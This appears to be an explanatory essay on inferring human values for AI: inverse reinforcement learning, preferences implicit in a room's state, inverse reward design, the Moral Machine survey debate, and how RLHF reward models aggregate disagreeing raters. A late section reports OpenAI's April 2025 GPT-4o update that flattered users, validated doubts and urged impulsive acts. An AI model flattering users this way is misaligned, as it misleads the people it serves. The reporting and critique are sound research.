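An observer who can interfere sometimes learns more than one who only watches. People with confirmation bias discount bad news more heavily the surer they already are. If the observer secretly ruins a run of meals at a diner's favorite restaurant, an unbiased diner will give up on it, while a confident diner with this bias will probably keep coming back. Biechy and colleagues show that a limited number of ruined meals is enough to tell these two apart with any desired accuracy, if the diner is sure enough of her favorite at the start. The test can fail for a fixed bias, which doesn't depend on how sure the person is. For example, someone who overlooks some good meals but notices every bad one will react to the ruined meals just as an unbiased diner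 would. Nobody has settled whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias.

Ruining dinners to learn this does a lot of harm, and asking the diner might do less. But a diner who remembers bad meals as good would probably also say that they were good.

### Learning the weights of named values

Most of this research infers a single reward function, which doesn't say which values it reflects. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to infer values by name. They start from a list of values that matter in some setting. Their algorithms use demonstrations and comparisons between courses of action to learn what each value means in practice and how much weight each person gives it. A person's reward is the weighted sum:

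$$R = w_1 R_1 + w_2 R_2 + \dots$$

They tested this in two simulations, one about firefighters and one about drivers choosing routes on a road network based on Shanghai's. The drivers' weights were harder to learn because the values were correlated. If the safest road is usually also the quickest, it is hard to tell from a driver's choices whether she cares about safety or speed.

This approach makes its normative assumptions easy to see, because someone has to write down the list of values. But it can't correctly identify a value that isn't on the list. If a driver takes a detour to pass her childhood home and the list has no entry for that, the method has to attribute the detour to one of the listed values or treat it as noise.

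### An intact vase

All of these methods need a record of what people did. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people's homes also hold evidence of what they want. By the time a robot arrives in a house, the people there have spent years arranging it to suit themselves.

Suppose a robot finds an unbroken vase on the floor of a room that its owner, Alice, has crossed five times. Someone who didn't care about the vase would walk carelessly and break it on half of all trips. Someone who cared would always step around it. Before looking, the robot considers both equally likely. A careless walker would leave the vase intact after five trips with probability $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$, so

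$$P(\text{cares} \mid \text{intact}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac{1}{32}} = \frac{32}{33}.$$

The robot can be 97% sure that Alice cares about the vase, though nobody ever mentioned it or recorded her walking past.

The strength of the evidence depends on how easily the vase could have broken. If a careless walker would break it on only one trip in ten, the probability that Alice cares drops to about 63%. If her route never went near the vase, the probability stays at 50%.

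Shah and colleagues built an algorithm that infers goals from the state of a whole environment. It considers the histories that could have led to the state the robot finds, and searches for the reward function that makes that state most likely. They tested it in small simulated worlds where the robot's instructions were incomplete. In one test, the robot was told only to go to a purple door, and it walked around a vase that stood in its way.

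A robot that avoids changing anything would also have spared the vase, so two other tests are more informative. In one, the robot had no instructions and found two apples in a basket near some apple trees. It inferred that Alice wanted apples and picked more. In the other, a toy train was running and one of two spare batteries was gone. The robot put the remaining battery in the train before the train stopped. Methods that penalize every change failed both the apple test and a harder version of the battery test, in which the instructions did not mention the train.

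The battery test also shows an identifiability problem on a small scale. The algorithm concluded that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked having batteries around, because either wish would explain the missing battery. The second inference made no difference here, but a robot that acted on it in another setting might throw batteries away.

### What the room cannot show

In another test, the vase stood far from Alice's usual path but directly on the robot's. The room would have looked the same whether or not she cared about the vase, so the algorithm gave the vase almost no weight and the robot broke it. When the researchers did not tell the robot where Alice had started, it also considered histories in which she would have had to pass the vase, and avoided it.

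Shah and colleagues note that the algorithm would not infer that people want to breathe, because the air contains oxygen regardless of what people do. It would miss people's preferences about anything else their actions never affected. The state of a home also depends on what its residents were able to do. A cold apartment may show what the landlord was willing to spend on heating, and an unused piano may belong to someone whose two jobs leave no time to play. The algorithm did worse at inferring that Alice wanted apples when the researchers had it assume she had been in the orchard for much longer than she had, since she could have picked many more in that time.

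Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to this method. A clumsy vandal who had tried five times to smash the vase and missed would leave the room in the same state as a careful owner would. The algorithm rules out the vandal by assuming that Alice is usually good at getting what she wants, which few people would dispute in the case of vases.

The researchers also had to tell the algorithm how the simulated world worked and which features to consider, including the number of broken vases. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) removes some of this work by training a neural network to simulate backward from what the robot sees. The method recovered fairly good behavior in simulated robot tasks from only a few snapshots. But the paper states that such information can't completely replace other guidance about what people want.

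### When the designer says nothing

People also leave behind instructions, and what those instructions omit can be interpreted in more than one way. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target quickly, over dirt where possible and otherwise over grass. She writes a reward function and tests it on maps with only dirt and grass. The robot later comes across lava, which her reward function doesn't penalize because she never thought of it.

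A robot that takes the reward function literally treats the silence as indifference and may drive into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat it as ignorance. They assume that an engineer tends to choose a reward function that produces good behavior in the situations she has in mind:

$$P(\text{written reward} \mid \text{true reward}) \propto e^{\beta \times (\text{true value of the resulting behavior in testing})}$$

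The test maps had no lava, so the robot would have behaved equally well in testing no matter what value the engineer gave lava. The fact that she gave it no value is therefore not evidence about what she wants.

Suppose that each step earns a reward of −1, and that the reward function gives lava a value of 0, though the true value of each square might be −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability. A direct route takes 4 steps and crosses two squares of lava, and a detour takes 10 steps over dirt. A robot that takes the reward function literally scores the direct route at −4 and the detour at −10, so it crosses the lava. Knowing that lava's value is uncertain doesn't change this choice if the robot uses the average of the three values, which is also 0. If the robot is also cautious and plans for the worst case, it scores the direct route at $-4 - 20 = -24$ and takes the detour.

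In simulations, robots that used this method drove into lava much less often than robots that took their stated goals literally. This was true even when the robots had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. All the robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava, so it sometimes labeled lava as "target".

Caution also has a drawback, because the robot would have avoided the unfamiliar squares even if they had contained gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the best use of the robot's uncertainty will be to ask the designer follow-up questions.

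Inverse reward design also applies when two things that occurred together in testing later stop doing so. Suppose a college trains a system to raise its graduation rate, and in its past records the students who graduated had usually also learned a lot. The choice of target then doesn't show whether the administrators care about graduation, learning or both. If the system finds that it can raise the rate by steering students into the easiest courses, the administrators may never have considered that case. Under inverse reward design, the system would hold back and ask them, though the students might give a different answer.

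## The Moral Machine survey and the answers it did not offer

Asking people what they want takes much less guesswork than inferring their goals from their behavior. But people can choose only from the answers a question allows, and the largest study of how driverless cars should behave in a fatal crash allowed only two answers.

The Moral Machine is a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. It shows a driverless car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on the outcome she prefers. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million of these decisions from more than two million people in 233 countries and territories.

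Visitors saw 13 dilemmas in a session. One was completely random, and the other 12 tested six attributes twice each: age, gender, fitness, social status, number of lives, and species (human or pet). The site also randomly varied who would die if the car did nothing, whether a group was in the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents also showed weaker preferences for sparing women over men, fit people over large people, and executives over homeless people. The preference for the young was much less pronounced in a group of countries that included Japan, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia. Awad and colleagues noted that Germany's official 2017 guidelines prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age. They didn't think policymakers had to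 follow the public, but they warned of a strong backlash when a driverless car sacrificed a child.

### From clicks to a number

To measure how much age mattered, the researchers calculated an average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the difference that one attribute makes to a group's chance of being spared:

$$\text{AMCE}_{\text{age}} = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old})$$

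The site set the other attributes at random, so young groups were no more likely than old ones to be crossing legally, and the effects of such attributes cancel out on average. The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing the old. In a choice between young and old, the two probabilities add up to 1, so respondents spared the young about 74.5% of the time.

That figure could describe very different populations. Suppose that 100 people in each of two invented towns are asked whether a car should save a child or an elderly man. In Alder, 75 people firmly believe that cars should save children first, and 25 firmly believe that cars should save the elderly first. In Birch, everyone thinks that a car should ignore age, but the site requires a choice, so 75 pick the child and 25 pick the man.

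| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Spare the child, with two answers on offer | 75 | 75 |
| Spare the elderly man, with two answers on offer | 25 | 25 |
| AMCE for age | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "Ignore age", if the site had offered it | 0 | 100 |

A car that favored children would suit most people in Alder and nobody in Birch.

### Adding a third answer

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested which kind of town the real world resembles. They recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched the two populations, and kept the 2,352 who passed attention checks. Each person answered eight questions about how to program driverless cars, each covering one attribute. A random half had to choose which group the car should save. The other half could also answer that the car should treat the lives of both groups equally.

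The group given two answers reproduced the Moral Machine's overall pattern. When a third answer, equal treatment, was available, it was the most popular on every question except whether to save more lives or fewer. For example, 87.7% of participants given two answers saved women over men, but 97.9% of those given three chose equal treatment.

These two percentages come from different people, but random assignment makes the groups comparable. At most 2.1% of participants wanted the car to favor women, so nearly all of the 87.7% must be people who would have preferred equal treatment. At least 87% of those who favor equal treatment would apparently save the women if they had to pick. This tie-break produced a larger majority than the Moral Machine found for sparing the young.

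Bigman and Gray ran two more studies with American participants. In one, the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. In the other study, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, over one that also considered age, gender and status.

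Bigman and Gray also asked what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between Black and white pedestrians. The totals might have shown a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people wanted racist cars on the road. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) had already argued that leaving race and ethnicity out of the survey was itself an ethical choice.

### The original authors' reply

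Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) answered in the same issue of *Nature* with *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They agreed that how preferences are measured can affect the results, and that their respondents could not say explicitly that age should not count, but they defended the survey on several grounds.

Nobody can yet observe which self-driving cars people buy, so researchers have to rely on hypothetical choices. The Moral Machine uses a standard method for this, which shows how much each attribute matters when it competes with others. Bigman and Gray asked about the attributes one at a time. Awad and colleagues thought these differences made the results hard to compare directly. The two methods might be measuring the same stable preferences in different ways, or people's preferences might be fragmented and not yet settled.

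They also argued that respondents could have expressed equality through their choices. Each dilemma involved at least two attributes, so someone who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it too and chosen based on another attribute, such as whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. If millions had done so, age would have ranked last among the nine attributes.

They next objected to Bigman and Gray's wording. The first two answers mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. It could just as accurately have read that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray's second study used more neutral wording, and the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

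Finally, Awad and colleagues presented unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After a session, users could open a page with a slider for each attribute, running for example from a baby to an elderly person. The middle of the slider meant treating both equally. Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's own choices. More than 99% of the people who saw the page, or 585,531 users, moved at least one slider. Their settings confirmed strong preferences for saving humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally. The choices had shown only weak preferences on gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians, and the most common slider setting for these was equality. The choices and the sliders clearly disagreed only on social status. Users had tended to spare high-status characters in their choices, but they favored equal treatment on the sliders. Awad and colleagues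 called this a possible implicit bias that users would probably be unhappy to see a car act on. They welcomed the use of several methods, since each has its own biases.

The objection to the wording is sound. The slider data are less convincing on age, because the 2018 paper describes the page as asking about the "self-perceived importance" of each attribute in the user's decisions. Someone who had just saved five children could truthfully report that youth had mattered to her, even if she didn't want age used in programming cars.

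Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) later used more concrete wording in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*. They argue that "equally" is too vague, because a car that ignores gender still has to hit someone. They gave 102 participants a third answer that stated a rule: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. The alternating version stated that the car would kill the doctor in some crashes and the homeless person in others.

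| Share choosing equal or impartial treatment | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, "treat equally" | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Bigman and Gray, reworded | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Paulo and colleagues, concrete rules | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Most people favored treating men and women equally however the question was worded. Majority support for treating ages equally depended on the wording, and in the last study 58.8% wanted the car to save the younger person even though they could choose an impartial rule. The sample was small, but it suggests that the Moral Machine's result for age reflects a real conviction for many people. Participants also preferred some impartial rules to others, choosing the impartial answer 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating.

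### A voting system trained on the clicks

The Moral Machine's original purpose was to study how people judge these dilemmas. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used it to automate the decisions. Three of the survey's authors also worked on that paper, including Edmond Awad. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad had described the survey's purpose as purely descriptive.

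The system learned from 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people. It describes each outcome by 23 numbers, $x$, such as how many women or dogs are involved and whether they are crossing legally. For each voter it learns a list of weights, $\beta$, that best explains her choices, using the formula

$$P(\text{voter picks } x \text{ over } z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x - z)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ turns a difference in score into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%. The system then averages the weights over all voters, and in an emergency it picks the outcome with the highest average score. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, under their model, a wide range of common voting rules would accept the same winner.

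This system could represent equal treatment by giving men and women the same weight, but it won't learn equal weights from people who save women as a tie-break. Suppose the average weight is 1.02 for sparing a woman and 1.00 for sparing a man. Under the formula, a voter with these weights would have a 51% chance of saving the woman, but the car would save her and kill the man every time. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless answers to cancel out when they combine the voters, but a tie-break that most voters share would remain.

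The team reports 98.2% accuracy for choices between two outcomes. This figure measures how often the averaged model agrees with a vote among the individual models. It can't show whether either one matches what the voters wanted, and the team acknowledges that it doesn't know what the actual voters would have decided together. The team also asks whether gender and profession should affect who lives.

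The system was meant only for cases where the car cannot avoid the crash and the law doesn't settle what to do. The team hopes to add ethical and legal principles that would take priority over the vote. A rule like Germany's would restore equal treatment directly, but it would come from legislators rather than the 18 million choices.

### More clicks of the same kind

With about 14 choices per voter, the individual models were rough. In a simulation with invented voters, the models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% after 100. More data would therefore have made the system better at predicting clicks, but it would not have told Alder from Birch. Let $e$ be the share of people who want the car to ignore age, $l$ the share of those people who pick the young when they have to choose, and $y$ the share of everyone else who favor the young. The survey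 observes only

$$P(\text{young}) = e\,l + (1 - e)\,y.$$

Unlimited responses would fix the left side at about 0.745. That value is consistent with nobody wanting equal treatment ($e = 0$, $y = 0.745$), everybody wanting it ($e = 1$, $l = 0.745$), or any share in between. We therefore cannot identify the share who want equality from these choices.

Following each person through many dilemmas would help somewhat. As Awad and colleagues said, a respondent who ignores age will show it in her choices. Someone who considers age only when the two groups are otherwise equal will show that too. But a respondent who always saves the child in such cases might want cars to do the same, or she might want them to ignore age but be unable to bring herself to choose a child's death. Her choices would be the same either way, however many dilemmas she answered. Some people may have found the choice objectionable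 and closed the page, leaving no answer.

Bigman and Gray's last study also offered only two answers, but one was a car that ignores personal features, so people could choose equality. What an analyst can learn therefore depends on which options people compare, not only on whether they are forced to choose. The same is true when raters pick the better of two chatbot answers.

### Language models and the survey's scores

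Researchers still use the Moral Machine to test and train AI. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) gave the survey's dilemmas to 75 configurations of language models and measured how far their AMCEs were from those of the human respondents. The distance shrank by about 21% for each tenfold increase in model size, which Takemoto treats as better alignment with human preferences. By this measure, a model that ignored age but otherwise matched people would be 0.49 away from them, even though it would be doing what most of Bigman and Gray's participants asked for. The scoring also accepts only a choice between the two outcomes, so a model that answered "treat them equally" would get no credit. Takemoto lists the mostly Western respondents among the study's limitations, but not the missing option of equal treatment.

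In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small neural network on the responses. It predicted 77% of choices correctly and learned a ranking of characters, with pregnant women and babies near the top and criminals, old women and homeless people near the bottom. It ranked homeless people low even though the survey's own users had tended to reject distinctions of status on the sliders. Goel and colleagues warn that such models inherit cultural biases and suggest ways to remove them. They interpret conflicting answers as "genuine moral uncertainty", but some of the conflict may come from people who wanted neither answer.

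In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) asked four language models whether a robot should first help, for example, a chief executive or a homeless patient, and compared the answers with the Moral Machine survey's results for four countries. They say that the survey results describe tendencies and don't prescribe what a robot should do. But they deliberately kept the forced choice, and no value on their scale of country scores stands for equal treatment. The scores run from 0 for the weakest preference in any country to 1 for the strongest, so Japan scores 0 on saving more lives even though its respondents preferred to save more.

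Two other papers from 2026 use the choices to study how to combine people's preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses the Moral Machine as one of its datasets. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* fits a set of weights to each of 137 countries and treats the countries as voters, much as Noothigattu and colleagues did with individuals.

Researchers sometimes have a practical reason to leave out the middle answer. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) tested how altruistic language models are. It first let them choose between helping themselves, helping others and a balanced option, and every model chose the balanced option every time. Those answers could not show differences between models, so the study removed the balanced option and made the models choose between the other two.

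## Human ratings used to train chatbots

Companies that train chatbots collect much of their preference data in the same format as the Moral Machine. A rater sees two responses a language model wrote to the same message and picks one. The data consists of the message, the chosen response and the rejected response.

### From ratings to a reward model

Raters can't judge every response a chatbot gives, so developers train a second model to predict their judgments. This reward model is a reward function learned from data, and it scores a response to a given message. Developers turn scores into predicted choices with the formula that described the commuter's choice of road, setting $\beta$ to 1. The formula then predicts that raters will choose a response 73% of the time over one that scores 1 point lower. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as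 possible.

The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some newer methods learn from the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model.

### What a comparison leaves out

*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a widely used public dataset made by the AI company Anthropic. A user who had just moved to a new city asked how to meet people. One response offered to connect the user with a service that could help. The other summarized research on how people make friends and find jobs. The rater chose the first, but the data doesn't show why, or whether she thought it was much better or only slightly better. She may have found the second response too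 long, or suspected that it had made up the research. Yeh and colleagues thought that neither response solved the user's problem.

Another user asked whether late at night was a good time to rob a neighbor's house, and both responses discussed how to do it. The rater had to pick one, and the neighbor, who had the most at stake, had no say in the rating. The reward model therefore learned that one way of helping a burglar was better than another.

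Three members of Yeh's lab relabeled 160 randomly chosen comparisons from the dataset, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. By majority vote, they called both responses bad in 25% of cases and preferred the response that the original rater had rejected in another 25%. The sample was small, and three researchers who work together may share tastes that the original raters didn't have. The three also disagreed with each other fairly often. Yeh and colleagues attributed only 2% of the low-agreement comparisons to plain mistakes. Most of the disagreement came from subjective questions, or from raters who cared about different things or set different standards for the same thing.

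### How a reward model combines raters who disagree

A reward model gives each response a single score even when raters disagree about it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater was. It proves that when there is hidden context, the standard method ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that amounts to ranking each option by its average win rate against the others.

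Suppose 100 raters compare three responses. Fifty-one of them rank A over B over C, and 49 rank B over C over A.

| Response | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.49 | – | 1.00 | 0.745 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.00 | – | 0.245 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has the highest average, so the reward model gives B the highest score and training pushes the chatbot toward B.

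This happens because, at the best fit, the average win rate that the model predicts for each response matches the real one. A response's predicted win rate rises with its score, so ranking by score and ranking by average win rate give the same order. The best-fitting scores predict that raters will choose B over A 67% of the time, A over C 69% of the time and B over C 82% of the time. These predictions give the correct average win rate for all three responses, but the 67% prediction is badly wrong, since only 49% of raters prefer B to A. If each response gets a single score, no set of scores can reproduce all three real percentages.

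The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of responses equally likely to come up. It also assumes that the reward model can give any response any score, with a small penalty on extreme scores to guarantee a single best fit. Real reward models are neural networks trained on limited data, so they will follow the Borda ranking only approximately. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that, unlike the candidates in an election, a chatbot's possible responses are almost unlimited and change as the model learns.

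B may be the better compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 49 people rank A last. But B's win depends on including C, which nobody ranked first. If the raters had compared only A and B, A would have won by 51 to 49. The choice of which responses to show can therefore change which one wins, even if no rater's opinion changes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 51 supporters of A pretended to prefer C to B, the averages would become 0.51 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.49 for B, and A would win.

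### A small nuisance and a large loss

With only two options, the Borda count follows the majority, which can be worse. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns from their ratings to mention the grant less, and poorer students lose advice they need to afford college.

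Suppose that reading a paragraph about the grant lowers the well-being of 51 students by 1 unit each, and that missing it lowers the well-being of the other 49 by 100 units each. Including the paragraph would lower the students' total well-being by 51 units and leaving it out would lower it by 4,900, but the students would still vote 51 to 49 to leave it out.

The votes would be the same if each member of the second group stood to lose only a hundredth of a unit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, it is impossible to tell from comparisons alone which response has the higher average benefit.

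They warn that it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences, so they don't conclude that stronger feelings should always count for more. They also prove that if hidden context acts like random noise that is independent for each response and has the same distribution for all of them, then under mild conditions the reward model's ranking matches average benefit. This assumption about noise may be roughly true when tired raters make careless mistakes about which recipe is clearer, but it isn't true of the grant, where the disagreement comes from who the students are.

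### Recording or detecting the disagreement

Anthropic's dataset combines ratings from people who chose the more helpful and honest response with ratings from people who chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both sets is trained without information about which instructions each rater had. The best-tested remedy detects this kind of hidden context without recording it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of just one. They then judged each response by a score near the bottom of its range, which penalizes responses that some raters would probably object to. They tested this with "jailbreaks", messages designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

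| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picked the response that raters found more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness ratings | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness ratings | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, with the cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score cut the rate of harmful preferences by almost half and lowered accuracy on ordinary messages by only two points. These tests measured how reward models scored existing responses, so a chatbot trained with one of these models might not improve as much. The method still learns from comparisons, which can't show how much the 49 students would lose.

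PRISM, a dataset that Yeh and colleagues describe, contains the preferences of 1,500 people in 75 countries, along with information about who they are. In this dataset, people's backgrounds affected the topics they raised as well as the answers they liked. Women and nonbinary people talked about LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people were more likely to bring up elections and travel. A company that recruits a narrow group of raters may therefore never collect ratings on some subjects.

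If the college company recorded its customers' incomes, it could see that richer and poorer students disagreed about the grant. It could then let the chatbot respond differently to each group, or give the poorer students' ratings more weight. The ratings wouldn't show which option was right, so someone at the company would have to make a normative assumption about whose needs come first.

### What the ratings are about

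In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) examined which human values appear in datasets used to train chatbots. They searched nine journals, most of them in philosophy and ethics, for the phrase "human value", and grouped 120 relevant articles into seven broad values. Five researchers then read 6,501 examples from Anthropic's dataset and labeled each with its main value.

| Main value | Share of examples |
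|---|---|
| Information seeking (for immediate practical use) | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

The team used these labels to train a classifier, which it applied to Anthropic's full dataset and two others. When people checked 500 of the classifier's labels, they agreed with 84%. Wisdom and knowledge was the most common value in all three datasets, accounting for 34% of Anthropic's examples, 67% of a dataset called Alpaca GPT-4 and 78% of OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons. Justice and rights was the least common, at 1.8%, 0.17% and 0.04%.

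Obi and colleagues acknowledge that one example often expresses several values, so choosing the main one is subjective. Their list of values comes mostly from Western sources, and they say a different list might give different results.

More seriously, the labels seem to describe what people asked about more than what raters rewarded. The classifier labeled an exchange about which military branch has the most personnel as wisdom and knowledge. In Anthropic's data, justice and rights made up 1.76% of both the chosen and the rejected versions, and the other reported shares were also nearly identical between the two. A reward model learns from the difference between the two versions, which this audit barely detected. The classifier processed at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) of each conversation, and the two versions differ only in the final response, so it may often have missed the part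 that the rater judged. The audit is better evidence that raters saw few conversations about justice, which would give a reward model little chance to learn what raters thought about it.

Researchers often don't say what they mean by values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (August 2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 about making AI follow human values. They found that 82% of the papers used preferences as a substitute for values, and 79% neither defined nor described values. Only 29 papers gave the number of raters, which was usually below 100. OpenAI researchers were more specific than most in a 2022 paper, stating that their method followed the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

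The sample probably exaggerates how much the whole field relies on preferences. Smart and colleagues looked only at papers that cited four well-known papers, at least three of which were about learning from human feedback. The count of 29 is also unreliable. The annotators agreed only 64% of the time on the question about the number of raters, compared with 86% on the question about preferences. Smart and colleagues also report that 77% of the studies with human raters left out the number. If the 29 studies were the remaining 23%, there would be about 126 studies with human raters, which is more than the whole sample.

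### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Most of these problems concern paid raters or invented customers, but companies also learn from their users' reactions. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time, and the new version was sycophantic. In its account of what went wrong, OpenAI said that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company soon restored the earlier version. The rollback took 24 hours, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*.

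ChatGPT's users can give a response a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. An update to ChatGPT added these reactions to the signals that training tried to maximize. OpenAI said they were often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had each looked helpful alone but may have combined to make the model flatter users. It said the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

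Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of responses and how much they used the product. Some of the company's testers had said that the model seemed slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but the results from users were positive and persuaded OpenAI to release it. OpenAI was partly testing the update with the same kind of data that had shaped it, like a hospital that trains a risk score on diagnoses and then checks it against diagnoses.

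The users may have sincerely liked the responses. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he is going to quit his job and cut off his sister, and it calls him brave. He might give the response a thumbs-up and regret both decisions a month later, but the thumbs-up would stay in the data. His sister couldn't rate the response. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

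Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky. The GPT-4o episode supports his view but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI changed several things at once and said only that each may have contributed. Thumbs-up data could still be useful if other signals counterbalanced it.

### The case against learning from observed behavior

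*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should avoid training AI on observed human behavior where they can. It recommends that people agree on explicit principles and build those in instead.

Rodemann and colleagues argue that many of the errors in human ratings don't shrink as the dataset grows. If the raters differ from the people who will use the chatbot, or tend to choose whichever response they read first, collecting more ratings from them will not fix the problem. Rodemann and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which people's standards shift as they get used to a chatbot's answers. Someone who has read hundreds of cheerful replies may start to find a plain one rude, and her ratings will then train the next chatbot to be cheerful.

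Rodemann and colleagues also point out that people often make choices that violate principles they accept. Most people agree that if they prefer $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, they should prefer $x$ to $z$. In experiments with many options, they often choose $z$ over $x$ anyway. The researchers regard this as a failure to keep track of the options, which an AI shouldn't imitate.

The statistical points are sound, and the flattering update fits them. The point about inconsistent choices matters less for reward models, which give each response a single score and so always rank responses consistently, though raters' confusion can still distort the scores. But requiring preferences to be consistent doesn't determine what people should prefer, and people who accept that rule can still disagree about whether a chatbot should mention the Pell Grant.

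As evidence, Rodemann and colleagues compare two ways of generating text from GPT2-XL, an older language model. One method's text more closely resembled human writing on one measure, while the other's scored higher on a measure combining two stated criteria, coherence and variety. Human judges chose the second method's text 66% of the time for coherence and 59% for fluency. This shows that imitating human writing and pleasing human readers are different goals. But it is weak evidence against learning from ratings, because neither method was trained on ratings and the researchers relied on human preferences to pick the winner.

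Rodemann and colleagues also present the case for using human ratings. OpenAI has found that training on human feedback can make a smaller model perform better than a larger one, for example at summarizing text. That is a good reason to use ratings when the task is clear and raters know what a good result looks like.

### Written principles and the role of an assistant

Some developers already use written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model criticizes its own responses against a list of principles, rewrites them and then trains on the improved versions. Anyone can read the principles and object to them, which is harder to do with thousands of ratings. But a principle such as "avoid harm" still needs interpreting, and a language model does much of the interpreting in this method. Smart and colleagues write that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models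 for its archives because of the company's claims about Constitutional AI, although nobody had independently evaluated it.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects should agree on. It argues that raters already work this way to some extent. When a company asks which response is more helpful or less harmful, a rater who follows the instructions judges the responses by that standard, and she may not pick the one she would most enjoy reading. Her ratings are then evidence about the standard, and the aim is to meet the standard itself.

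On Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. It respects other people as well as the values behind a request, which can matter more than the request. This standard would give OpenAI a reason to call the flattering responses a failure even when users liked them. An assistant that met it would help the man at midnight think about his decision and give some weight to his sister.

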